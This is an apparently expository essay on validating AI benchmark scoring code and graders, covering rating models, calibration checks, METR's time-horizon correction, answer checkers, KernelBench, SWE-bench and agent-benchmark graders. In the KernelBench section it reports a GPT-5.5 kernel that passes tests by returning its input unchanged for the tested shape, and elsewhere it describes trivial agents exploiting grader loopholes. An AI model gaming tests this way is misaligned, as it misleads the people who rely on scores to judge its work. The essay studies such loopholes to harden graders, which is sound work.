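Chatbot Arena and similar platforms rank models from people's votes between two answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference. On the scale used in chess, model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. To test the rating code, the tester assigns ratings to a few imaginary models, simulates votes and checks whether the fitted ratings have the right differences. Only the differences matter, because adding 50 points to every model changes no probability.

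Ties are a likely source of faults. Suppose two equally good models tie in 30% of votes, and the code records each tie as a win for the model listed first. If the same model is always listed first, it appears to win 65% of the time and gains a lead of about 108 points. A test without simulated ties would miss this fault.

Correct code will not always recover the true ranking from simulated votes. If two models are 5 points apart and 10,000 people vote between them, the weaker one comes out ahead in about 7% of simulations. The tester should therefore check the fitted differences against their expected variation instead of requiring the right order every time. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that the top model in a real ranking, Chatbot Arena, can change when 0.003% of the votes, chosen for maximum effect, are removed. This can happen even when the rating code is correct,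 because the leading models are so close.

### Recovering many known values

Checking whether a program recovers one known value has two weaknesses. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so one miss proves little. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution of plausible values, and their 95% intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time only on average over that prior.

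Talts and colleagues proposed a more thorough check in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). For a model's accuracy, it works like this:

1. Draw a true accuracy from the prior, for example a uniform one between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a results file with that accuracy.
3. Run the code, which returns a set of plausible accuracies given the file. Take nine of them.
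4. Count how many of the nine are below the true accuracy. This rank is between 0 and 9.
5. Repeat many times and draw a histogram of the ranks.

If the code is correct, the true accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the nine values, so each of the ten ranks should come up equally often, or about 100 times in 1,000 simulations. If a fault makes the code count every attempt twice, the nine values will be too close together and the true value will fall below or above all of them too often. On a large benchmark, the lowest and highest ranks will then each come up about 167 times. If the code tends to overestimate accuracy, the low ranks will be too common.

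Faulty code can also produce a flat histogram. Code that ignores the results file and returns random draws from the prior does so, because the true value and the nine others then come from the same distribution. The spreadsheet check for constant outputs catches this fault easily, because a file of all passes and a file of all failures should not give the same answer. The tester can also rank another quantity, such as how well each accuracy fits the simulated file. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity affects which faults the method can detect.

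The check requires fitting the model many times, and *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) warns that this can be infeasible when each simulation is slow. The check also mostly tests typical draws from the prior. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) instead simulate from parameter values that remain plausible given the real data. For a benchmark where the leading model passes nearly everything, this concentrates the test on high accuracies.

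The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from many results, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A tester could invent both sets of values, simulate scores from them with realistic gaps, and check whether the code recovers the values. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test for scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. With simulated data from 100 to 200 model families, intervals for the framework's main parameters contained the true values close to 95% of the time. The simulated data followed the same formulas that the method assumes, so the result supports the estimation method but can't show that real models follow those formulas.

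### METR's time-horizon correction

METR corrected a fault in its own analysis code in March 2026. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the code assumes that an agent succeeds at a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

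Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The code was supposed to choose the h and β that best fit the agent's passes and failures. Instead, it maximised ten times the measure of fit minus β². The β² term, a form of regularisation, penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow.

The effect on h depended on the agent's strength. A strong agent succeeds at most tasks in the collection, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% too far to the right, which makes the agent's horizon too long. A weak agent's horizon tends to be too short. Medium-strength agents were less affected, so an author who tested the code only with one of them could easily have missed the problem.

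METR's update log dates the correction to 3 March 2026. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The earlier figure is from METR's Joel Becker, in an interview quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR had also revised many estimates in January, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) attributes those changes to more tasks and new evaluation infrastructure.

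Nobody could have recognised the 14.5-hour estimate as wrong by looking at it, because the 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee. Testing the code on one simulated agent with a known horizon would not have exposed the fault either, for the same reason. If the interval's width is a rough guide to chance variation, averaging the results for about 300 simulated agents of similar strength would make a shift of this size stand out. Even correct code may be off on average for such strong agents, since METR has no tasks over 30 hours long. It is therefore useful to compare the code's results with those from a second, independently written fit on the same simulated data.

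Correct scoring code can lower a model's score when the model succeeds at more tasks. In METR's analysis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, though its 80% horizon almost doubled. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A metamorphic test requiring that more successes never lower the score would therefore flag code that implements the formula correctly.

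Whether to keep that formula is a question about the method, and simulated results can't settle it. METR tried several reasonable alternatives, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5, but each alternative could recover its own parameters from data simulated under its own assumptions. The same limit applies to the trend across models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that different growth curves fit METR's results about equally well but give different forecasts.

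## Testing answer-matching rules and the hidden tests that grade code

Simulated results files test only how the scoring code handles verdicts it has already received. To test the verdicts themselves, a program has to generate answers and know which are correct. For short answers, it can start from the answer key and make altered versions, which should pass if they keep the meaning and fail if they change it.

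When a benchmark asks for code, the grader usually runs the submitted program on hidden inputs. Some benchmarks draw these inputs at random, so the grader already does randomised testing. Anyone testing such a grader must check whether the inputs are varied enough to expose a wrong program.

### Rewriting the answer key

Suppose the key to a physics problem is "12.5 km". A generator could make these edits:

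| Edit | Example | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal zeros | 12.50 km | Pass |
| Fraction | 25/2 km | Pass |
| Spacing and punctuation | 12.5  km. | Pass |
| Markup | `**12.5 km**` | Pass |
| Converted unit | 12,500 m | Depends on the rule |
| Missing unit | 12.5 | Depends on the rule |
| Changed digit | 12.6 km | Fail |
| Wrong unit | 12.5 m | Fail |
| Several candidates | 12.5 km or 13 km | Fail |
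| Negation | not 12.5 km | Fail |
| Empty answer | | Fail |

Two of the verdicts depend on what the benchmark told the model. If the instructions prescribe a format, Zhu and colleagues count an answer that ignores it as a true failure. If the instructions don't mention units, the rule is unclear, and somebody has to settle it before the test can continue. The tester also has to check the changed digit against the grader's tolerance, since 12.6 is within 1% of 12.5 and a grader with a 1% tolerance should pass it.

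The rows with several candidates and a negation are meant to catch graders that only check whether the answer contains the key. A model can pass such a grader by listing every possibility. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The weakness and an unvalidated language-model judge together inflated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

The tester should measure the two kinds of error separately:

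```
false_negatives = mean(not grade(edit(key), key)
                       for key in keys for edit in same_meaning)
false_positives = mean(grade(edit(key), key)
                       for key in keys for edit in near_misses)
```

A grader's two kinds of error, failing correct answers and passing wrong ones, can cancel out in the overall score. If a grader fails 10% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, a model that solves half the problems still scores 50%, even though a tenth of the verdicts are wrong. With the same grader, a model that solves 90% of the problems scores only 82%.

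Even empty answers can cause scoring errors. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a language model that compares mathematics answers with the answer key. The researchers tested it on 273 constructed cases from two sets of competition problems, including answers that were off by one, had leading zeros or ended in a full stop. It made only three errors, all of which were marking an empty answer as correct, out of 60 empty answers in the test. The errors did not affect the study's results because other code marks empty answers as incorrect.

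### Four mathematics checkers on the same test

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers this way, all used for both benchmarks and training. The generator applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 answer keys, which led to 307,420 verdicts. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker claims to handle the edited answer's format, so the percentages below cover slightly different sets of edits.

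| Checker | Accepted a correct rewriting | Rejected it | Gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after clean-up | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Math-Verify is a library from the AI company Hugging Face, and LaTeX is a typesetting language for formulas. Spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX set-up's failures. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` as a match for itself but rejected the same text with a full stop after it. The two Math-Verify set-ups gave different results on about half of the rewritten answers, though some of these answers were in formats that the plain set-up isn't meant to read. A paper that names the library but not the set-up therefore omits a detail that can change its scores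 a great deal.

The three-stage checker never rejected a correct rewriting, but it returned no verdict on any set or unreduced fraction. Fixing this requires repairing the parser, not the comparison.

This checker also gave false positives when the correct answer was a large number. It accepted answers within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, or one part in 10,000. If the key is a whole number K and the answer is K + 1, the relative difference is 1/K, so the checker rejected off-by-one answers when K was below 10,000 and accepted them from 10,000 upwards. With a tolerance of 1%, it would accept them from 100 upwards.

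A tester who draws keys between 1 and 1,000 would never find this behaviour, because the rule accepts off-by-one answers only when the key is 10,000 or more. Of Xin's 1,287 off-by-one answers, 206 had keys that large, so the overall false-positive rate of 16.0% hides the threshold. With the log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000,000, a third of the keys are 10,000 or more, and eight near misses give a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. Whether it is a fault depends on the question. An error of one metre in 10 km may be acceptable, but a question about the number of ways to arrange some objects has only one right answer.

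Xin's rates show which formats a checker mishandles, but not how many points a model would lose, because models use some of these formats more often than others.

### Error rates on real model answers

To measure how often an answer-matching rule errs in practice, researchers need answers that models wrote and a trusted verdict on each. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of graders used in training and found that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

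*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a larger test, which used model answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers passed were correct. But on average the checkers passed only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge which answers were correct, so its mistakes affect these figures.

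*TinyV* (2025) reports a much higher number. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers, so it depends partly on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker fails 10% of correct answers and passes no wrong ones. If a model solves 700 of 1,000 problems, the checker rejects 70 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, so 19% of the rejections are mistakes. If the model solves 900, the checker rejects 90 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the share rises to 47%. With the same checker, a larger share of rejections will therefore be mistakes as models improve.

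*TinyV* sorts the causes of correct answers being rejected into seven broad classes and 31 finer types. Differences in language were the most common cause, especially where the answer key or the model's answer contained words. A generator that only varies number formatting would miss these. The tester can first read a few hundred real rejections, then write edits that imitate the correct answers among them.

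### A stress test with harder wrong answers

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,000 tasks built from 500 existing scientific and technical programs. In each task, an agent working at a command line sees some of a program's inputs and outputs and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The grader runs both programs on hidden inputs and compares the results, which may be tables, sounds or three-dimensional shapes. It has to allow for harmless differences, such as the order in which a file lists the parts of a shape.

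An initial test used conspicuous changes to correct outputs, and the grader rejected them. Li and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate a grader's reliability, so they built a harder suite:

- They changed one value deep inside an output and left the structure intact. The grader rejected all 2,940 of these.
- They ran the original program with one hidden input replaced by a value from the public examples, which imitates a submission that ignores that input. The grader rejected all 9,901.
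- They moved a number by a set multiple of the allowed tolerance. The grader accepted every change up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every change from 1.01 times.

The final grader made no errors on the suite's 35,873 cases. For 2,940 random cases without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. But the suite was no longer an independent test, because the researchers had used it to set the grader's tolerances.

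They then froze the grader and generated 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, using kinds of change they had not used before, such as wrong units and outputs spliced together from two runs. This time the grader accepted three of the 800 invalid outputs and rejected six of the 400 valid ones.

Six of the nine disagreements were false rejections, all involving the same three-dimensional shape divided into different triangles. The grader therefore rejected a quarter of the 24 valid shape cases, although its overall false-negative rate was 1.5%. In the other three disagreements, the grader accepted wrong answers. Two of these were circuit outputs that were off by one unit but within the relative tolerance, similar to the off-by-one answers in Xin's test.

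Some expected verdicts were wrong. When people reviewed 200 of the cases without seeing the grader's decision, they disagreed with the expected verdict in four. By their judgement, the grader accepted two of 100 invalid outputs and rejected two of 100 valid ones. An edit that looks certain to change the meaning may not do so near a tolerance limit, so a tester should read the cases where the grader's decision differs from the expected verdict before concluding that the grader is wrong.

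### Comparing a submission with a reference program

Li and colleagues' grader needs no stored answers because the original program can calculate the right output for any input. Older coding benchmarks test each problem on a fixed, often short, list of inputs. HumanEval, a set of Python problems from 2021, is one example. In 2023, EvalPlus gave it about 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, because many wrong programs had passed the original tests. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

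Adding tests does not always make verdicts more accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar comparison on MBPP, another set of Python problems, in which 15.3% of the sampled programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses random inputs instead of a list. Each of its 250 problems gives the model some code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for a faster GPU kernel, a low-level program that runs on a graphics chip. The grader does roughly this:

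```
for seed in range(5):
    x = random_input(seed)
    expected, actual = reference(x), submission(x)
    assert (abs(actual - expected) <= 0.01 + 0.01 * abs(expected)).all()
```

The tolerance is necessary because two correct kernels may add the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Having the expected output for every input gives a tester the strongest possible oracle, but wrong kernels still pass because of the inputs and the tolerance.

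The standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. One of the problems is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 that returns the input unchanged if it has the shape used in the test. The test contains no negative numbers, so the kernel passes, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. The first test with random inputs between −1 and 1 would have exposed it. Zhu and colleagues mention a related problem, ReLU of x − 2. The correct output is zero for every number between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zero passes.

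The tolerance can also hide a fault completely. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a KernelBench problem that applies softmax to lists of 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The grader allows an error of 0.01, about 4,000 times the average share, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes here too. When the inputs are between 0 and 1 and a list has 270 or more numbers, no share can exceed about 0.0101, so the grader always accepts zeros.

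More random draws would not help in any of these cases. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) reports that five random tests usually give the same result as 100 and concludes that a small number is generally sufficient. Each input already contains thousands or even millions of random numbers, so the first test tends to reveal any fault that an ordinary value can trigger. But all 100 tests draw from the same distribution, so if it contains no negative numbers, they will all miss a fault that only a negative number triggers.

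### How many wrong kernels pass

Zhu and colleagues include three items on random tests in their checklist for agent benchmarks. The tests should cover edge cases. They should vary everything relevant about the input, such as data types, memory layouts and value ranges. The code under test should also be sensitive to the inputs, which rules out the ReLU examples. KernelBench failed all three, partly because it varied only the numbers and not the shapes or memory layout.

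To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each of the simpler problems and asked a language model, o3-mini, to look for flaws and write a test for each. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier kernel-writing project. KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. In one kernel that had passed, the number of parallel threads could exceed the number of values to process, and the extra threads read uninitialised memory. The fixed test size never triggered this error. The 31-point figure applies to that project's kernels, and other models may make such mistakes more or less often.

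*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an even larger gap on another collection. The original KernelBench check accepted 2,472 of 2,638 kernels, and a stricter checker rejected 1,487 of those. Of those rejections, 958 came from a test that involves no tolerance, so rounding doesn't explain all of the disagreement. A newer KernelBench check with a tighter tolerance still accepted 1,263 kernels that the stricter checker rejected.

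Du and colleagues took a different approach and planted faults in correct kernels for 188 of the problems. They counted only the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input exposes. The official check missed 16.9% of them, but the rate varied widely between types of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus in place of plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
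| Meaning | Ties resolved the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Leftover data at the end skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | A thread doesn't wait for the others | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running totals kept with too few digits | 78.6% |

Whether a test catches a boundary fault depends on the shape of its input. A GPU processes data in blocks, and the code that handles an incomplete final block runs only if the input size is not a multiple of the block size. KernelBench's sizes are usually multiples, so that code rarely runs.

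As a rough check on whether the planted faults resemble real ones, the researchers asked a language model for 60 optimised kernels. Three were wrong. One of these did not compile, and the other two had faults that fit the types in the table.

### Repairs, and inputs that are too wide

Zhang and colleagues repaired the check by testing each kernel on four versions of the input: the original numbers and the same numbers times 3, times 0.01 and times −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the fake ReLU kernel. They also tightened the tolerance to 0.001. Under their full protocol, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means they were slower than PyTorch on average. The drop came mostly from a fairer comparison, not from wrong kernels. PyTorch could now use a fast mode of the chip that the original benchmark had left off. The new inputs alone reduced the speed-up by 15%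 on the simplest problems and by 3% on the next level.

The repaired check catches 8.5 percentage points more of the planted faults than the original, by Du and colleagues' measure. Of that gain, 4.0 points come from the four input versions and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. Multiplying the inputs by a constant cannot expose a boundary fault, no matter how many constants the tester tries.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shapes fixed. Programmers often write a kernel for one size to make it faster, and they consider this legitimate. Zhu and colleagues count a kernel as wrong if it fails on other shapes. Both positions are reasonable, so the task description should state which one applies, just as it should state whether an answer needs a unit. Without that statement, part of the 31-point overestimate comes from a disagreement about the rules. The choice of rule matters to users,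 since anyone who changes the size in the layer whose extra threads read unfilled memory gets wrong numbers without a warning.

Making the inputs as extreme as possible creates false negatives. When a kernel adds 4,096 large positive and negative numbers, most of the total cancels out and the rounding errors remain. Du and colleagues found that with inputs 300 times the normal size, a correct kernel can exceed the tolerance. When they rebuilt a published method that draws the size of the numbers from a log-uniform distribution over six powers of ten, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Wide distributions work well for finding parser faults, but when testing kernels, the tester should first run each input through a second kernel that is known to be correct and discard the input if that kernel fails.

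With this safeguard in place, Du and colleagues looked for the best small set of inputs for each problem. Two inputs caught 98.0% of the planted faults, while the five official inputs caught 83.1%. To check for overfitting, they chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, where two inputs caught 94.8%. The best pair was usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The ordinary input is still necessary because a targeted input can hide other faults. If most of the numbers are zero, for example, a kernel that reads from the wrong position often finds another zero and gives the right result by accident.

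A language model can write the targeted inputs. On 1,154 faults that had survived the official check, purely random inputs caught 21.6%. Inputs from a model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs caught 42.9%. When the researchers also gave the model the list of fault types and the safe range of sizes, its inputs caught 61.0%, though it had more attempts this time. When they showed it the changed lines of code, its inputs caught 57.3%, apparently because it wrote them for the examples it was shown and not for the other faults.

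*RESOLVE* (2026) describes a ready-made alternative with ten families of input distributions, from which a tester selects for each operation. The families include data that is mostly empty, numbers that nearly cancel, tied values and unusual lengths. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes checks on sizes that the benchmark never uses, repeated with 16 random seeds before each submission. Its researchers also found a fault in their own scorer, which for a time counted an evaluation as correct even if it had run too few tests. This fault, which no choice of random numbers would have revealed, would have been caught by a conservation rule requiring the number of completed tests to equal the number planned.

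### Adding tests to SWE-bench

Benchmarks built from real software projects rarely have a reference program that can check the output for any input. SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report and the project's code, then grades the repair by running the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked, although later audits found flawed tests in it.

The UTBoost project added tests to SWE-bench to find wrong repairs that had passed. Zhu and colleagues report that it found them in 5.3% of the Verified tasks and 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. Removing the false passes lowered agents' scores by only about two points on average, but the scores were so close together that this reordered them, changing 24% of the leaderboard entries on one benchmark and 41% on the other. (Zhu and colleagues' introduction and appendix differ on which figure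 belongs to Verified.) Du and colleagues note that EvalPlus had also changed the ranking of models on HumanEval.

One of the wrong repairs is to a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and should skip any pair with a missing value. The repair removes missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. It passes the project's test because that test deletes x and y from the same rows, so the lengths always match. A random test that deletes values from each column independently would expose the fault in most draws. It would also reach a worse case, in which both columns lose five values but from different rows. The lengths then match, so the function fits a curve to mismatched pairs without raising an error.

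### Running the reference solution repeatedly

All of these tests look for wrong programs that pass. To find correct programs that fail, a tester can submit the reference solution repeatedly, since it should pass every time. The input stays the same, but environmental conditions such as timing, memory and network access vary randomly between runs.

*Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, 2026) describes running the original developers' repairs through the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In the first set-up, the repairs passed only 454 of the 500 tasks. Downloading the official software environments again raised this to 481, and the company network caused some of the remaining failures. The Centre then ran the repairs ten times on a clean system outside that network. An average of 492.8 tasks passed per run, with 491 passing every time, two passing in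 nine of the ten runs and seven always failing.

A single run would have found the seven tasks that always fail, but the two unreliable ones are harder to find. If a task fails in 10% of runs, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

The same group found much more serious problems in FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks in which agents add features to existing software. The reference solutions passed only 37.31% of the tasks on average. Repairing the software environments raised this to 83.33% and raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.03%.

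Although the average was 83.33%, only 42.3% of the tasks passed in all 20 runs. The Centre for Software Excellence group tried keeping only the 112 tasks that had passed five runs in a row, but some of those failed later. This is to be expected, because a task that fails in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of passing five in a row. Finding and fixing the causes worked better. Some tests failed only when they ran in parallel with others, and some tasks needed more memory. After fixing these problems and removing one task, the group reached an average of 99.81% over ten runs.

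A grader that passes everything would reach 100% on this test, so a high result doesn't mean that the grader is strict. The group therefore recommends also submitting an empty repair, which should score zero.

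## Testing the graders of multi-step agents

A grader of multi-step agents needs other tests besides an empty repair. A tester can usefully randomise the final state, the log and the way a run ends, but choosing the agent's actions at random works badly.

### Why random actions rarely find faults

Suppose a simulated airline has 12 tools and 500 bookings, and a task requires changes to three bookings in a set order. An agent that picks a tool and a booking at random gets each step right one time in 6,000, so about one in 216 billion three-call sequences completes the task. The grader correctly rejects nearly all the others.

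A grader's rejection of random runs is weak evidence that it works. A grader usually makes several checks and passes a run only if all of them succeed. Suppose it makes six, and a bug makes the sixth always succeed. The bug changes the verdict only if a run satisfies the first five requirements and violates the sixth. If a random run has a 5% chance of satisfying each requirement, independently of the others, this happens about once in 3.4 million runs, and the tester needs about 10 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester can expose the same bug with a single run by taking a correct run and breaking only the sixth requirement.

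Abrich (2026) tested the graders of two benchmarks in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena is a set of browser tasks in business software. Abrich gave each grader correct runs of other tasks. The graders rejected all 2,571 runs from more distant tasks, but Abrich considers this weak evidence because those runs were wrong in so many ways that any of a grader's checks could have caused the rejection. The graders also rejected all 118 runs from tasks that differed in a single detail, such as an amount or a recipient, which was a harder test.

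### Doing nothing and replaying the reference solution

A do-nothing agent takes no useful action and should score zero on any task that requires work. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The do-nothing agent passes because these tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct final database is therefore the original one, and the grader passes any run that leaves it untouched, whether or not the agent looked up the ticket. The code works as intended, but it gives a justified refusal and inactivity the same score. The benchmark's developers could require the log to show a lookup, or publish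 the do-nothing agent's score as a baseline.

Other trivial agents expose different flaws in the graders. The graders for a few τ-bench tasks search the agent's reply for text from the database, so an agent that copies the entire database into its reply passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a WildClawBench task in which an agent had to summarise the chapters of a text but stopped after reading the file. The harness's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but it still received a perfect score.

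*Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, a post by joe-b-security, reports that the older harness of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts a run with no test results as a pass. The ten perfect scores in the post came from deliberately tampered runs, however, and the newer harness doesn't have this fault. A do-nothing agent would not expose the fault, because the tests would still run and fail. To find it, a tester has to give the scoring code an empty list of results.

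Many benchmark builders test their graders with both an agent that does nothing and a replay of the reference solution. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria* requires both checks for Terminal-Bench tasks. *Anchor* (2026) reports that across 300 tasks in business-planning software, the reference solution always earned full reward and doing nothing always earned zero.

A grader can score both of these runs correctly and still be very lenient, because the runs are opposite extremes. For example, a grader that checks only whether the database changed would pass the reference solution and fail the do-nothing agent. A grader can also be too strict, because agents often solve a task in a way its author did not foresee. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls reference scripts necessary but not sufficient for this reason. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends turning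 the log of a failed agent run into an alternative solution script and stepping through it. If the agent's solution is correct, the tester has found a false negative and gained another correct run to edit.

### Editing a correct run

Abrich edited reference solutions by hand and ran them through the benchmarks' normal interfaces. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. The edited version sends the last one twice, so one coworker receives two requests for the same money. AppWorld's tests passed the edited version because they match requests to expected payments by recipient, which merges the duplicate with the original, and they never count the requests.

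A pass alone does not prove that the grader was wrong, because repeating an action sometimes has no effect and leaves the final state correct, as when a user likes a song twice. Abrich therefore wrote a separate end-state check as a second oracle. Before the grader ran, this check compared the number of changes in each database table with the number in the correct run. The table shows the results of repeating the last write in each of 48 AppWorld tasks.

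| Effect of the repeat | Grader failed the run | Grader passed the run |
|---|---|---|
| More changes than the correct run | 9 | 6 |
| The same number of changes | 0 | 33 |

The six passes in the first row are confirmed false positives. Many of the other 33 are probably harmless, but all 33 remain unconfirmed because the check counted changes without comparing the stored values.

The graders did much better when the requested work was missing or wrong. AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 such runs, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. The other nine edited runs left out a field that already defaulted to the requested value, so the saved records were correct. All the confirmed false positives came from runs that did the task and also changed something else.

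In WorkArena, Abrich's edit filled in a form field that the task had not mentioned. A script in the web page sets a warning flag when it detects such a change, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When called only once, after submission, the grader passed all 36 valid edited runs. Abrich had scheduled 84 pairs of edited and correct runs, but 48 were unusable, mostly because the benchmark generated a new serial number each time or because the extra field could not be edited.

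Abrich then called the grader after every field entry, which is closer to how some agents run. The result depended on the order of the entries:

| Extra field | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 12 fields tested | First | Failed |
| Drop-down menu (4 fields) | Last | Failed |
| Text or link to another record (8 fields) | Last | Passed |

According to Abrich, a drop-down menu reports a change immediately, while a text box reports it only when the user leaves the field. If the text box is the last field, the user leaves it by clicking "submit", and the new page erases the flag before the grader reads it. A tester who always adds the extra field first would never find this fault. If a form has five requested fields and the program inserts an extra text field at a random position, the extra field comes last in one run out of six on average, so 17 runs give a 95% chance of exposing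 the fault.

The repairs were small. For the payment task, Abrich added a check that the number of new requests equals the number of coworkers who still owed money. The other affected AppWorld task adds songs to a queue, and its new check compares the growth of the queue with the number of songs requested. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed, including one that had started playing music without being asked, which counting songs cannot detect. In WorkArena, a copy of the grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

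Abrich read the graders' source code first and wrote edits aimed at possible weaknesses, so six false positives in 48 tasks is not an estimate of how often AppWorld's grader is wrong. The 48 tasks are three variants each of 16 templates, and variants almost always received the same verdict, so the six amount to two separate faults. The edits also don't show how often real agents make these mistakes. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same request twice, but all 29 failed.

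To estimate the error rate of the graders in Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a selection of 82 hard tasks, the team had a language model review 1,414 real agent runs inside the tasks' own environments. The model agreed with about 97% of the graders' verdicts, though it can make mistakes too. The team had already repaired these tasks over several rounds, so unrepaired graders could be much worse.

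A tester can also edit the final state instead of the actions, which avoids rerunning the task. Abrich cites a study in which Sun made harmful changes to correct final states from three agent benchmarks. The graders rejected 100 of the 110 altered states, and the ten they missed again all involved changes outside the task.

The test code can also be at fault. In an earlier version of the WorkArena test, Abrich's code and the grader shared an object in memory, and the test overwrote the serial number the grader expected. Abrich first counted nine affected runs as confirmed false positives but later withdrew them.

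Mutation testing of the grader can show whether a set of edited runs is varied enough. The test runs in *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) include the reference solution, an empty run, a run without its last database change, and a correct final state with one damaged file. One of the paper's conditions for trusting a grader's verdicts is that if any single check is deleted, at least one test run must expose the deletion.

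### Faults in the simulated tools

A grader that compares databases relies on the simulated tools to change them correctly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 34 tools from four benchmarks against the descriptions that agents see. For each tool with a test adapter, a person or a language model turned the description into rules. A program then called the tool with arguments from the simulated database, including some that met the tool's conditions and some that violated them. It compared the database before and after each call.

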